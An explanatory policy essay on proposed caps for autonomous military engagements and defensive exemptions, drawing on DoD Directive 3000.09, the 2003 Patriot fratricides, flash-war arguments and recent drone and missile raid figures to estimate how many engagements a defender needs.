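# Self-defense exemptions from caps on autonomous military engagements

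## Caps on autonomous engagements and the problem of defense

A cap on autonomous engagements is a proposed limit on how many times weapons may choose and attack targets by themselves in a given period before a human has to approve more. It is meant to prevent autonomous weapons from escalating a clash between armed forces beyond what the governments involved want. No state is known to have adopted a numerical cap.

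It runs into trouble as soon as somebody fires missiles at the side that has accepted it. Suppose a warship may carry out ten autonomous engagements an hour, and twenty missiles arrive within two minutes. The rule that keeps the ship's computers from widening a war also keeps them from shooting at the eleventh missile, unless an officer can approve more shots in the seconds left. Most proposals therefore include a defensive exemption, a clause that lets defensive fire continue outside the cap. (The nearest rule in force, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets no cap but spares some defenses against "time-critical or saturation attacks" a round of senior review.)

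### What a cap counts

An engagement is one decision to use force against one target. A launch is the firing of one interceptor or other munition. Defenders may need two or more interceptors to stop one missile, so launches can outnumber engagements. If a ship fires two interceptors at each of twenty incoming missiles, it makes twenty engagements and forty launches. A cap of thirty engagements would let it fire at all twenty missiles, but it would reach a cap of thirty launches after the fifteenth. The choice of unit matters even more for guns. Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that US warships carry as a last defense, fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft, according to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021). If every round counted as a launch, the gun would reach a cap of thirty in less than half a second.

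A drafter also has to separate interception, which means stopping an incoming missile, drone or aircraft before it does harm, from outward action, which means force against people, vehicles, launchers or sites. Shooting down a rocket is interception, but destroying the truck that fired it is outward action, even if the crew is loading another rocket.

A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defense can handle in the time available. Weapons that get past the defense are called leakers. Saturation depends on the defender as much as on the attacker, so a cap on engagements can create it. A ship that could physically stop twenty missiles but is allowed to engage only ten can be saturated by eleven.

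### Approving, supervising, or absent

A human can approve each shot, supervise a weapon that fires by itself, or have no part in the individual decision. Specialists usually describe these as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Pentagon's terms roughly match these categories, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while a human watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon, in the broadest sense, needs no further human intervention after someone activates it.

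Sources draw the line between "in" and "on" the loop differently. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defense systems, uses a five-step scale on which a person who merely approves a target picked by a program is "on" the loop. Just Security puts the same person "in" it. Bode and Watts add that when the system works at machine speed, a required approval can in practice become a veto, with only a few seconds to object.

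The definition of "human in the loop" matters for a cap because only engagements without a human decision count toward it. If reflexively tapping an "approve" button counts as a decision, a crew can stay under any cap by tapping the button for each shot. A usable rule would have to describe what the person does and with what information, rather than rely on the word "loop".

### The flash-war argument

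The main argument for having any cap is the risk of a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other so fast that the fighting escalates in ways people struggle to control. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, described this scenario in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization.

The name comes from the stock market. In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and helped produce about $1 trillion in losses, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania. Markets responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no circuit breakers.

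A cap on autonomous engagements is an attempt to build a circuit breaker like the one that halts trading on a stock exchange. The analogy weakens here because an exchange can halt every trader at once, while a state that caps its own weapons doesn't stop the other side's missiles.

Automated defenses could escalate a conflict through what *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls "tight coupling", in which one action directly causes the next and people have little time to notice and step in. For example, a patrol drone might stray across a boundary, and the other side's defenses might classify it as an attacker and shoot it down. The first side's software could then locate and destroy the launcher, and the second side's software could treat that as an attack on its territory and answer with a larger strike, all without any human decision. Horowitz and colleagues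 note that faster automated reactions may help when only one side has them and do harm when both do. They also worry that a government that fears losing within hours would have a reason to escalate early, in the worst case with nuclear weapons.

Scharre also says in the interview that a commander can tell soldiers they may use force to defend themselves but must not start a war. People can work with that instruction even though it is vague, but he doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions in the same way. A defensive exemption gives roughly the same instruction to machines and the people who configure them.

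No flash war has happened, so none of this evidence comes from observing one. Scharre says that militaries have made little use of automated defensive modes in actual conflicts. Several works still warn of the danger. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) counts "unanticipated escalation" among the new risks of AI-powered weapons, and Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024) predicts that military competition will likely end in war at machine speed. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) is much more skeptical, and jokes that such a war is ten years away and always will be. That skepticism became slightly harder to defend in February 2025, when, Just Security reports, Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find, choose and strike targets with no operator, though this is still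 far from two arsenals reacting to each other.

### Decisions speed up more than missiles do

The best reply to the flash-war argument is that missiles, aircraft and ships take time to travel. A trade completes almost as soon as an algorithm orders it, but in war, software can cut the time for a decision to nearly nothing without shortening the travel time.

Horowitz and colleagues supply good examples, although they are arguing about other things. Automation might speed up the order that sends an aircraft or ship after a submarine, they write, but the trip itself still gives the submarine's crew time for countermeasures. They also work out that a Russian nuclear torpedo with a reported top speed of 70 knots would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait. (They count this as a danger, because two governments might be trying to end a war while a torpedo that nobody can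 recall is still on its way.)

The reply does not cover cyberattacks, jamming and lasers, which take effect almost at once, or drones that are already close to each other. Travel time also helps only if somebody uses it to think. But the reply seems right for missiles and ships at long range, where the time available is minutes or hours rather than milliseconds. That is often long enough for an officer to decide whether to strike back at a launch site.

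A missile's flight time is often too short for a commander to decide whether to intercept it. A missile that flies at 300 meters a second and first appears on a ship's radar 15 kilometers away arrives in 50 seconds, and the interceptor needs some of those seconds for its own flight. If the commander waits ten minutes, the launcher may have moved, but the missile will already have hit the ship. The time weapons take to travel is therefore a reason not to panic about flash war, and also a reason to limit outward action more tightly than interception.

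### How an automated air defense works

An air defense system consists of radars, a command module that processes their data, launchers or guns, and interceptors. The steps below combine descriptions from Bode and Watts and from John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked for more than 35 years with Patriot, the Army's main air and missile defense system.

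| Step | What the system does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A search radar picks up an object | Add outside information, such as known flights |
| Tracking | The computer works out its course and speed | Compare the track with that information |
| Classification | The computer checks the track against approved engagement zones and, on some systems, friend-or-foe signals | Question the label and apply the rules of engagement |
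| Weapon assignment | The command module ranks the threats and pairs each with a weapon | Set the priorities in advance |
| Launch | In manual mode the system waits for approval; in automatic mode it fires | Authorize the shot, or stop it |
| Flight | The interceptor steers toward the target | On Patriot, abort the missile |
| Assessment | Sensors check whether the target is gone | Hold back a further shot |

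The last step can lead back to the earlier ones. If the interceptor misses, the system may fire again, so one engagement can involve several launches. Many such sequences also run at the same time. The radar of Aegis, the system that coordinates the weapons of US cruisers and destroyers, can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

The most important human decision comes before the raid, when somebody chooses between manual and automatic mode, even though a person can on paper step in at almost any point. Hawley writes that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all-or-none and gives operators few chances to influence what the system does next. He doubts that supervision can solve this, because people are bad at staying alert for something that almost never happens. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes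 of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be, in effect, fully automated.

This is a problem for the simplest kind of cap, which stops the machines after a set number of engagements and requires a human's permission to continue. The request would reach the operator in the middle of that one minute. Bode and Watts think that a meaningful answer requires the operator to understand how the system picks targets, know what is going on around it, and be able to challenge its choices. A crew can still give permission without meeting any of these conditions.

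### Automatic modes since the 1980s

Faster attacks led navies and armies to give up the human decision to fire. In the Second World War, gunners still tracked aircraft by hand, with sights that corrected their aim. Supersonic aircraft and better missiles then left less time to respond. In 1967, small attack boats supplied by the Soviet Union sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying anti-ship missiles. Bode and Watts trace the development of Phalanx to the alarm that followed the sinking.

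The US Navy first installed Phalanx in 1980, on the carrier USS *Coral Sea*. The gun searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, fires and checks the result by itself. NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ship systems, says it works this way because the threat is seconds from impact and the response has to be faster than human reactions. The first Aegis ship followed in 1983. According to the Arms Control Association's review of Scharre's book *Army of None*, Aegis has a mode called "auto-special" in which it can launch missiles on its own at anything it has identified as a hostile plane or missile, while operators keep the ability to abort.

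Patriot, which protects forces and sites on land, entered service in January 1984. Its automatic mode borrowed control logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything incoming was a target. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told its crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched to it during the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to manage each engagement.

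At least 89 states now operate air defense systems of some kind, according to a count cited by Bode and Watts. Many of the most automated systems guard a single ship or site, where the attacker has to come to the defender and the outcome depends on the last seconds. A cap without an exemption would require their owners to give up a capability they have relied on for about forty years.

### Wide enough and narrow enough

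The exemption has to be wide enough for defenders to survive a raid and narrow enough that the cap still limits autonomous engagements. US forces tried several ways of balancing these requirements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. None of them was a numerical cap, but the approaches Hawley describes resemble successive versions of such an exemption.

At first Patriot crews could fire in self-defense. A Patriot unit classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and shot it down. The rules permitted the shot because permission to fire at incoming missiles in practice covered anything the computer classified as one.

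Commanders then wanted a second look before anything fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had the units put their launchers on standby, so that a human would have to bring them back to ready. Soon afterward radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. An officer at the battalion ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. With the batteries still in automatic mode, the order amounted to an order to fire, and the first available launcher did. Its interceptor found no ballistic missile and destroyed a US Navy F-18. (Horowitz and colleagues describe the humans in both shootdowns as "in the loop", with final authority over firing. That is hard to square with Hawley's version, and shows how little the phrase settles.)

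After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from engaging anything without specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Hawley judges that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". By luck, no more ballistic missiles came, so this rule, the strictest of the three, was never tested against one.

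## Defensive exemptions already in force or under negotiation

American commanders improvised their 2003 rules for Patriot during a war. The standing US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in January 2023. Its defensive exemption is the obvious model for a cap, but the wording would need to be adapted because it exempts some weapons from a review by senior officials, while a cap would need an exemption from a limit on firing.

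### An exemption from review

Under the current text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Three have to approve it again before fielding, which means putting it into operational use. Four classes of weapon skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
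- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", if they protect installations with personnel or platforms with personnel on board
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against materiel

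Exempt weapons still go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process. They need realistic testing and a legal review, and their design must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before development and again before fielding, officials must document that the weapon belongs in an exempt class. A commander who wants to use it for another purpose must first get senior approval.

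The directive does not limit the number of engagements for any weapon, exempt or not. Its closest provision requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. This works roughly like a cap, except that the commander chooses the limit and doesn't have to specify a number of engagements. A government that wanted a numerical cap could add one to this clause in a few words.

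Timing is a bigger obstacle to copying the exemption. Officials decide whether a weapon is exempt from review by considering its purpose, long before anybody attacks. A ship's defensive gun, for example, qualifies while the ship is in port. A cap applies during the fighting, so an officer or a computer has to determine within seconds whether the attack under way is of the exempt kind. Wording that works for a lawyer with months to decide may be useless in that time.

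### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Pentagon widened the defensive exemption when it rewrote the directive.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Targets of supervised defensive weapons | Anything except humans | Materiel |
| Defense of installations with people | Static defense | Static defense, including networked weapons located elsewhere |
| Defense of crewed platforms | Onboard weapons | Onboard or networked weapons |
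| Defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt if operator-supervised and used against materiel |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | Exempt | Exempt |
| Bounds on each engagement | Time | Time and area |
| Waiver of senior review for urgent need | Yes, but the legal review stays | Yes, with no mention of the legal review |

Networked defense makes military sense because launchers that are spread out are harder to destroy together, and one battery can cover for another. But networking also removed a physical limit that needed no enforcement. A gun bolted to a ship can only defend what is near the ship.

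The new exemption for uncrewed vehicles and vessels omits the words "local", "intercept", "attempted" and "time-critical or saturation", all of which appear in the exemption for crewed ships and bases. The Pentagon therefore attaches looser conditions to defending a drone than to defending a ship with 300 sailors on it. This looks backwards, and it could tempt a commander to send a drone forward as a pretext.

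Both the 2012 and 2023 versions let the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause expressly kept the legal review, and the 2023 clause doesn't. This change probably matters less than it seems, because a separate paragraph of the 2023 text still requires the military services to ensure a legal review, and the waiver does not extend to that paragraph.

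### How far the words stretch

The Department of Defense doesn't define "local" in the directive, and the weapon may now be far from the site it protects. The word still excludes a weapon that searches a whole theater of war for enemy drones, but if a military links enough bases, "local" defense could cover a country. The list of protected places can also grow. According to ExecutiveGov, separate Pentagon guidance on countering drones allows the secretaries of the military services to designate facilities and assets based on risk assessments, and to delegate that power to the service chiefs.

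The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, defines local defense more narrowly. It limits local defense to a "specifically defined geographic defensive area" or a high-value physical asset, and to a defined period that officials have approved for the system. A cap could adopt both limits and add a numerical one.

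The word "intercept" is mainly what keeps the exemption defensive. But the directive lets the weapon intercept "attacks" and target "materiel", which includes missile trucks. A determined lawyer could argue that destroying a truck before its next launch intercepts the next attack. A drafter can rule out this reading by listing what the weapon may shoot at, such as missiles, drones and aircraft in flight toward the protected site.

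"Attempted" excludes an attack that an enemy might make tomorrow and an enemy battery that is merely within range. The word is harder to apply to a drone circling a base, which may be filming or waiting for a signal to dive. The directive has no test for when an attempt begins, so commanders would have to rely on their rules of engagement. Under US rules, commanders may act in self-defense against hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent use of force. If they interpret intent broadly, "attempted" would cover attacks that are only suspected.

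For a numerical cap, the worst problem is the "or" in "time-critical or saturation attacks". A single missile fifty seconds away is time-critical. If a cap of ten engagements an hour exempts every time-critical attack, the very first missile falls under the exemption, and the cap never applies to missile defense at all. Some drafters may want exactly that. A drafter who wants the cap to hold until the crew is overwhelmed should exempt only saturation attacks, and should define them by what the crew can handle. Suppose an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, and all the missiles will arrive within fifty seconds. The officer can approve five shots at most, so a sixth missile makes it a saturation attack. (The real threshold would be lower, because the interceptors need time to fly.)

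Limiting targets to materiel keeps the weapon from selecting people as targets, but it doesn't protect people inside a target. Fighter jets are materiel, including the British Tornado and the US Navy F-18 that Patriot units shot down in 2003. The 2012 wording, which barred "selecting humans as targets", had the same gap. So does Gillibrand's bill, which defines materiel targets to include military aircraft, vehicles and vessels without requiring that they be unoccupied. A defense that could never fire at a crewed aircraft would be useless against bombers, but a cap could exempt fire at missiles and drones and keep a human decision for anything that might have a pilot.

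"Operator-supervised" describes the weapon's design rather than the operator's conduct. The design must let operators stop an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". This excludes a weapon that nobody can stop after activation, but it doesn't limit how many weapons one person may supervise, and a Patriot system with Hawley's bored crew would satisfy it. A drafter writing a cap would do better to specify how many weapons one operator may watch and how many seconds that operator must have to stop a shot.

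Gillibrand's bill also shows how a small difference in wording can change what an exemption covers. It would ban autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions. One repeats the directive's saturation-attack clause almost word for word, but the bill drops the clause on uncrewed vehicles. Another reads only "Interception of surface-to-air missiles". Armies fire surface-to-air missiles at aircraft, so read literally the exception covers weapons that protect aircraft. If the drafters meant interception *by* surface-to-air missiles, it covers Patriot and most other ground-based air defenses, and does not require the defense to be local or supervised by an operator. The general conditions on testing and human control would still apply.

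The U.S. Senate bill is also stricter than the directive about approval. It would require an official at the level of under secretary or above to approve every category of autonomous weapon before operational deployment, including the supervised defensive weapons that the directive exempts from this kind of approval.

### The overdue update

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a broad instruction to adopt AI faster across the military and intelligence agencies. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 directive is the latest public version. Anyone drafting from it should check for a replacement first. NSPM-11 also provides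 for a classified annex, so some of the policy may stay secret.

Supporters and opponents of a cap can both cite the memorandum. It directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a cap looks like a barrier. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action, and a cap is a fairly direct way to provide that ability.

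The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on for their missions. A contractor therefore couldn't control a cap itself and disable the weapon once it reached the limit. The Pentagon could still order a weapon with a built-in cap, as long as the government controlled the cap.

Congress may write part of the policy into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that would codify the 2023 review process, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets and set up a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. These provisions don't include a cap, but they would be useful for one, because nobody can enforce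 a limit on engagements without reliable records of them. The House Armed Services Committee has its own section on updating the policy. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put robust guardrails in the bill.

### The cost of saying no

While the directive's update is pending, the Pentagon has been speeding up its defenses against drones. On September 28, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo telling officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone requests as operational risks. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, says the memo mainly targets slow radio-spectrum approvals, safety reviews and software authorizations for systems that protect bases and infrastructure in the United States.

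Hegseth's corrected counter-drone guidance of November 5 requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone hub (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Hegseth wrote in both the original and corrected versions that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

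Nothing in Vincent's account suggests that the memo changes Directive 3000.09 or permits autonomous fire that the directive forbids. Legal reviews continue, and now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The memo would affect a cap by changing officials' incentives. Turning down a request creates a record that goes up the chain of command, while approving a badly tested system creates no such record unless the system later shoots down the wrong thing. An official who is unsure therefore has a fairly clear career incentive to approve.

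A numerical cap is a clear example of a self-imposed restriction. On a broad reading of the memo, any officer who declined to approve an eleventh engagement would have denied a request to use counter-drone capabilities and would have to report it, even if the officer had a good reason, such as doubt about what the radar was tracking.

Hegseth is right that delay can get people killed and that officials who cause it often face no consequences. But the memo, as Vincent describes it, has officials record only the harm from delay. The incident repository in the Senate committee's draft would supply much of the missing information. A government that adopts a cap should probably keep both records, so that it can compare the attacks that got through while a weapon waited for permission with the mistaken shots that waiting prevented.

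### Limits without numbers

International proposals focus more on limiting how a weapon operates than on who approves it beforehand. In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommended effective human supervision and limits on the types of target, the duration, geographical area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for example to places without civilians.

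The position has no general exemption for defense. A ship's missile defense can still meet most of the position's restrictions because it fires at military objects, protects a small area and has an operator who can switch it off. A battery that guards a city would have more trouble with the restriction on use near civilians, even though its purpose is to protect them.

The nearest thing to a cap in the Red Cross position is "scale", for which it gives no number. The Red Cross wants a human to be able to exercise judgment about a specific attack, which is a different aim from preventing flash wars. By that standard, a ship that shoots down twenty missiles in two minutes may be less worrying than a drone that searches for targets for a month and fires once, because the ship's officers know roughly what their weapon will shoot at, where and when. Under a cap that counted only engagements, the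 ship would rank as more worrying.

Governments have discussed similar limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2023 the convention's group of experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the targets a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The group's later draft, known as the rolling text, developed limits of the same kind. The 2023 conclusions have no separate exemption for defensive systems. An exemption would add little, because the limits apply only when necessary and a government under missile attack can conclude that no limit on scale is necessary.

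The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention operates by consensus, so a binding cap would need the agreement of the states with the largest air defenses. They would be unlikely to accept one without a generous defensive exemption.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, considers the American directive a poor substitute for one. It objects that the directive is only a policy, which later officials can rewrite, and that the Pentagon can waive the senior review in urgent cases. NSPM-11 supports the first objection, since a single memorandum was enough to order a new version. The waiver matters less for defensive weapons, because most of them are exempt from the senior review anyway.

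American officials have generally replied that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons, and that no single level of human control suits all of them. In the directive, the Department of Defense aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but says this doesn't mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". This is a good argument for letting a ship shoot down incoming missiles beyond its cap, but a much weaker one for letting the ship's computer bomb the launch site.

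## Measuring how many engagements a defender needs

The number of engagements a defense needs beyond its cap depends on how many weapons reach it in its worst few minutes. Governments almost never publish that number, but they do publish totals for a night or a day, usually for a whole country. On November 16, 2026, for example, Russia's Defense Ministry claimed that its forces had shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones overnight, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026).

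Those drones came over many hours and headed for targets from Moscow to the Black Sea, so any one battery probably faced a small share of them. A figure like that is therefore not proof that a defense needs hundreds of engagements in minutes.

### From a nightly total to a rate

For one defended site, a rough estimate is:

peak rate = (weapons the site must engage ÷ minutes over which they arrive) × peak factor

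The peak factor is how many times busier the worst minutes are than the average minute. Each of these terms takes some work to derive from press reports.

Even the count can mislead, because published totals may cover different hours and different weapons. In what appears to be the largest Russian raid so far, on May 13–14, 2026, Russia launched about 1,484 drones and missiles within 24 hours, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Hits Ukraine With Record 1,400+ Drones Amid Renewed Peace Push*. President Volodymyr Zelensky's figure was 1,567 drones, according to The Standard's *Russia pounds Ukraine in heaviest wartime drone attack over two days*. The lower figure leaves out 139 drones from before 8 a.m. on the first day and includes 56 missiles from the following night; adjusting for both gives exactly 1,567.

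The number of engagements can also differ from the number of incoming weapons. *Burn Rate* (Cicurel 2025), a study of the costs of the June 2025 war for the Washington think tank JINSA, reports that Iran fired 574 ballistic missiles at Israel that month. It estimates that the defenders tried to stop only about 258 of them and let 316 fall where nobody lived. A drafter who assumed one engagement per missile would have estimated more than twice the real demand. For drones, the same assumption can give too low a number, because a drone that flies across a whole country may pass several defended areas, each of which may fire at it.

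To measure an attack's duration, a drafter needs the time between the first arrival and the last, not each weapon's flight time. Twenty missiles launched together on ten-minute flights give defenders up to ten minutes of warning, but they also land together. Kyiv Post is unusual in giving clock times. It reports that Russia launched 753 drones between 8 a.m. and 6:30 p.m. on May 13, or about 72 an hour, and 731 drones and missiles between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., or about 52 an hour. These are launch times or close to them, so they are only a proxy for arrival times.

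The next step is to divide by defended area. On the night of the 1,336 drones, Moscow's mayor said that about 600 were flying toward the city. Air defenses destroyed most of those far away and shot down 191 on the approach to Moscow. The batteries around the capital therefore accounted for about 14 percent of the national total. (They may have fired at more, since the 191 doesn't include drones that they missed.)

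Finally, the peak factor is mostly guesswork. Suppose the 191 drones came independently, at random moments of a ten-hour night. The average would be 1.6 drones every five minutes, but chance alone would put five or six into the busiest five minutes, according to the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random arrivals. But attackers don't launch at random. If Ukraine had timed half of the drones to arrive in a single ten-minute wave, the batteries around Moscow would have faced almost ten a minute. So the same nightly total could mean a peak of about one drone a minute or about ten, and the published figures don't show which is closer.

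### The raids so far

Russian raids on Ukraine have grown roughly twentyfold in two and a half years. The record in November 2023 was about 75 drones, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia launches biggest drone strike of war so far on Ukraine* (2023). A year later it was 188, according to Meduza's *Ukraine’s Air Force reports record drone numbers in overnight Russian attack* (2024). Russia broke the record several more times after that, including in September 2025 and on March 24, 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia launches record 948 drones at Ukraine in 24 hours* (2026).

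Ukraine's raids on Russia are now larger than Russia's on Ukraine, at least by Moscow's count. The 1,336 drones of mid-November were the most Russia had claimed in one night. In early October, its Defense Ministry claimed 1,750 drones in 24 hours, according to DonPress' *Москва заявила о рекордной с начала войны атаке Украины* (2026).

Iran attacked Israel directly in April 2024, October 2024 and June 2025, and then fired at Israel, the Gulf states and American bases in the war that began on February 28, 2026. Figures for that war's opening day are harder to find than running totals. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), comes closest, with an estimate that Iran launched around 700 missiles and drones a day for "maybe the first two or three days". *Factbox-Iranian missiles and drones fired at Gulf countries* (Mills,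 2026) compiles the Gulf governments' own numbers as of the fourth day, and Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026) gives totals for the Gulf after a month. *Six key takeaways about Iran’s missiles, two months into the war* (2026), by the missile defense specialist Ralph Savelsberg in Breaking Defense, gives a cumulative figure for Israel.

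| Date | Attack | Weapons reported | Claimed stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 25, 2023 | Russia on Ukraine | About 75 drones | 71 drones | Novaya Gazeta Europe |
| Nov. 26, 2024 | Russia on Ukraine | 188 drones, 4 ballistic missiles | 76 drones shot down, 95 more lost from radar | Meduza |
| Sept. 7, 2025 | Russia on Ukraine | 818 drones and missiles | 751 | Interfax-Ukraine |
| Mar. 24, 2026 | Russia on Ukraine | 948 drones, 34 missiles | 906 drones, 25 missiles | Interfax-Ukraine |
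| May 13–14, 2026 | Russia on Ukraine | About 1,484 drones and missiles in 24 hours | No combined figure | Kyiv Post |
| Oct. 5–6, 2026 | Ukraine on Russia | No launch figure | 1,750 drones, 17 cruise missiles in 24 hours | DonPress |
| Nov. 15–16, 2026 | Ukraine on Russia | No launch figure | 1,336 drones | ABC News |
| Apr. 13–14, 2024 | Iran on Israel | About 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles, 120 ballistic missiles | About 99% | Israeli military |
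| Oct. 1, 2024 | Iran on Israel | About 200 ballistic missiles | No figure | Cicurel |
| June 13–24, 2025 | Iran on Israel | 574 ballistic missiles, at most 40 in one wave | 86% of those engaged | Cicurel, citing the Israeli military |
| Feb. 28–Mar. 3, 2026 | Iran on four Gulf states | 541 missiles, 1,326 drones | 524 missiles, 1,254 drones | Mills, added up |
| Feb. 28–Mar. 30, 2026 | Iran on the Gulf states | Almost 1,200 ballistic missiles, 4,000 drones | No figure | Bloomberg Government |
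| First ten weeks from Feb. 28, 2026 | Iran on Israel | 650 ballistic missiles | Almost 90% | Breaking Defense |

The cumulative totals help in judging how many interceptors a country should buy, but they are nearly useless for setting a cap because they don't show how many weapons arrive at once. The United Arab Emirates detected 186 ballistic missiles and 812 drones in the first four days of the 2026 war, an average of about ten weapons an hour. A national cap of ten engagements an hour would have failed in the first large salvo, even though it roughly matches that average. The total of 650 missiles fired at Israel has the same problem, because Iran launched large salvos only in the first two days.

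### Slow drones and fast missiles

In the daytime half of its record raid, Russia launched 753 drones in ten and a half hours, or 1.2 a minute. They flew at about 20 regions of Ukraine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If the drones had divided evenly, each region would have received about 38, or one every 17 minutes. The division was surely uneven, but even a region that received a quarter of the drones would have faced a new one only every three or four minutes on average.

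Officers also have more time to approve shots against ordinary drones. Ukrainian drones cruise at about 150 kilometers an hour, according to ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026). At that speed, a drone takes six minutes to cover 15 kilometers, compared with 50 seconds for the missile in the earlier example, although drones fly so low that a radar may not spot them that far out. The raid required hundreds of engagements, but they were spread over a working day and across a country. At ten seconds per approval, an officer could approve six shots a minute, which would be many times the average needed in such a region but too few for a ten-a-minute wave like the imagined one at Moscow.

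The largest wave of ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel in June 2025 had 40 missiles, by Cicurel's count. Nobody seems to have published how long the wave took to arrive, but we can estimate limits. Breaking Defense describes the 2024 and 2025 raids as having dozens of missiles in the air at once, and a missile takes roughly twelve minutes to fly from Iran to Israel. If all 40 were in the air at one moment, they all landed within the next twelve minutes, a rate of at least three a minute. If Iran's crews timed the launches well enough for all 40 to land within two minutes, the rate was 20 a minute.

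Israel wouldn't have engaged the whole wave. If it engaged the same share as in the war overall, about 45 percent, the wave required 18 engagements, at a rate between 1.5 and 9 a minute. A single officer could just about approve engagements at the slower rate but would be overwhelmed at the faster one.

The October 2024 attack was bigger, with about 200 missiles. If we assume pessimistically that all of them were in the air together, and apply the same 45 percent share, Israel would have needed about 90 engagements in twelve minutes. That is probably the closest any of these raids comes to "hundreds of engagements in minutes", and several batteries and ships would have shared that national total.

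Iran's attack on Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that US forces use, is an unusually clean case for a single site. On June 23, 2025, Iran fired 14 ballistic missiles at the base, and two Patriot batteries stopped 13 of them with about 30 interceptors. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it the largest single Patriot engagement in US military history, but a cap would count it as 14 engagements, one for each missile. A cap of ten an hour for the base would have run out with four missiles still on their way, while a cap of 20 would have covered all 14.

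The missile raids support the argument for a defensive exemption, as long as the stated need is dozens of engagements within minutes rather than hundreds. The drone raids did involve hundreds, but not within minutes. Combining the total from one kind of raid with the time from the other gives a requirement that none of these raids clearly shows for any one site.

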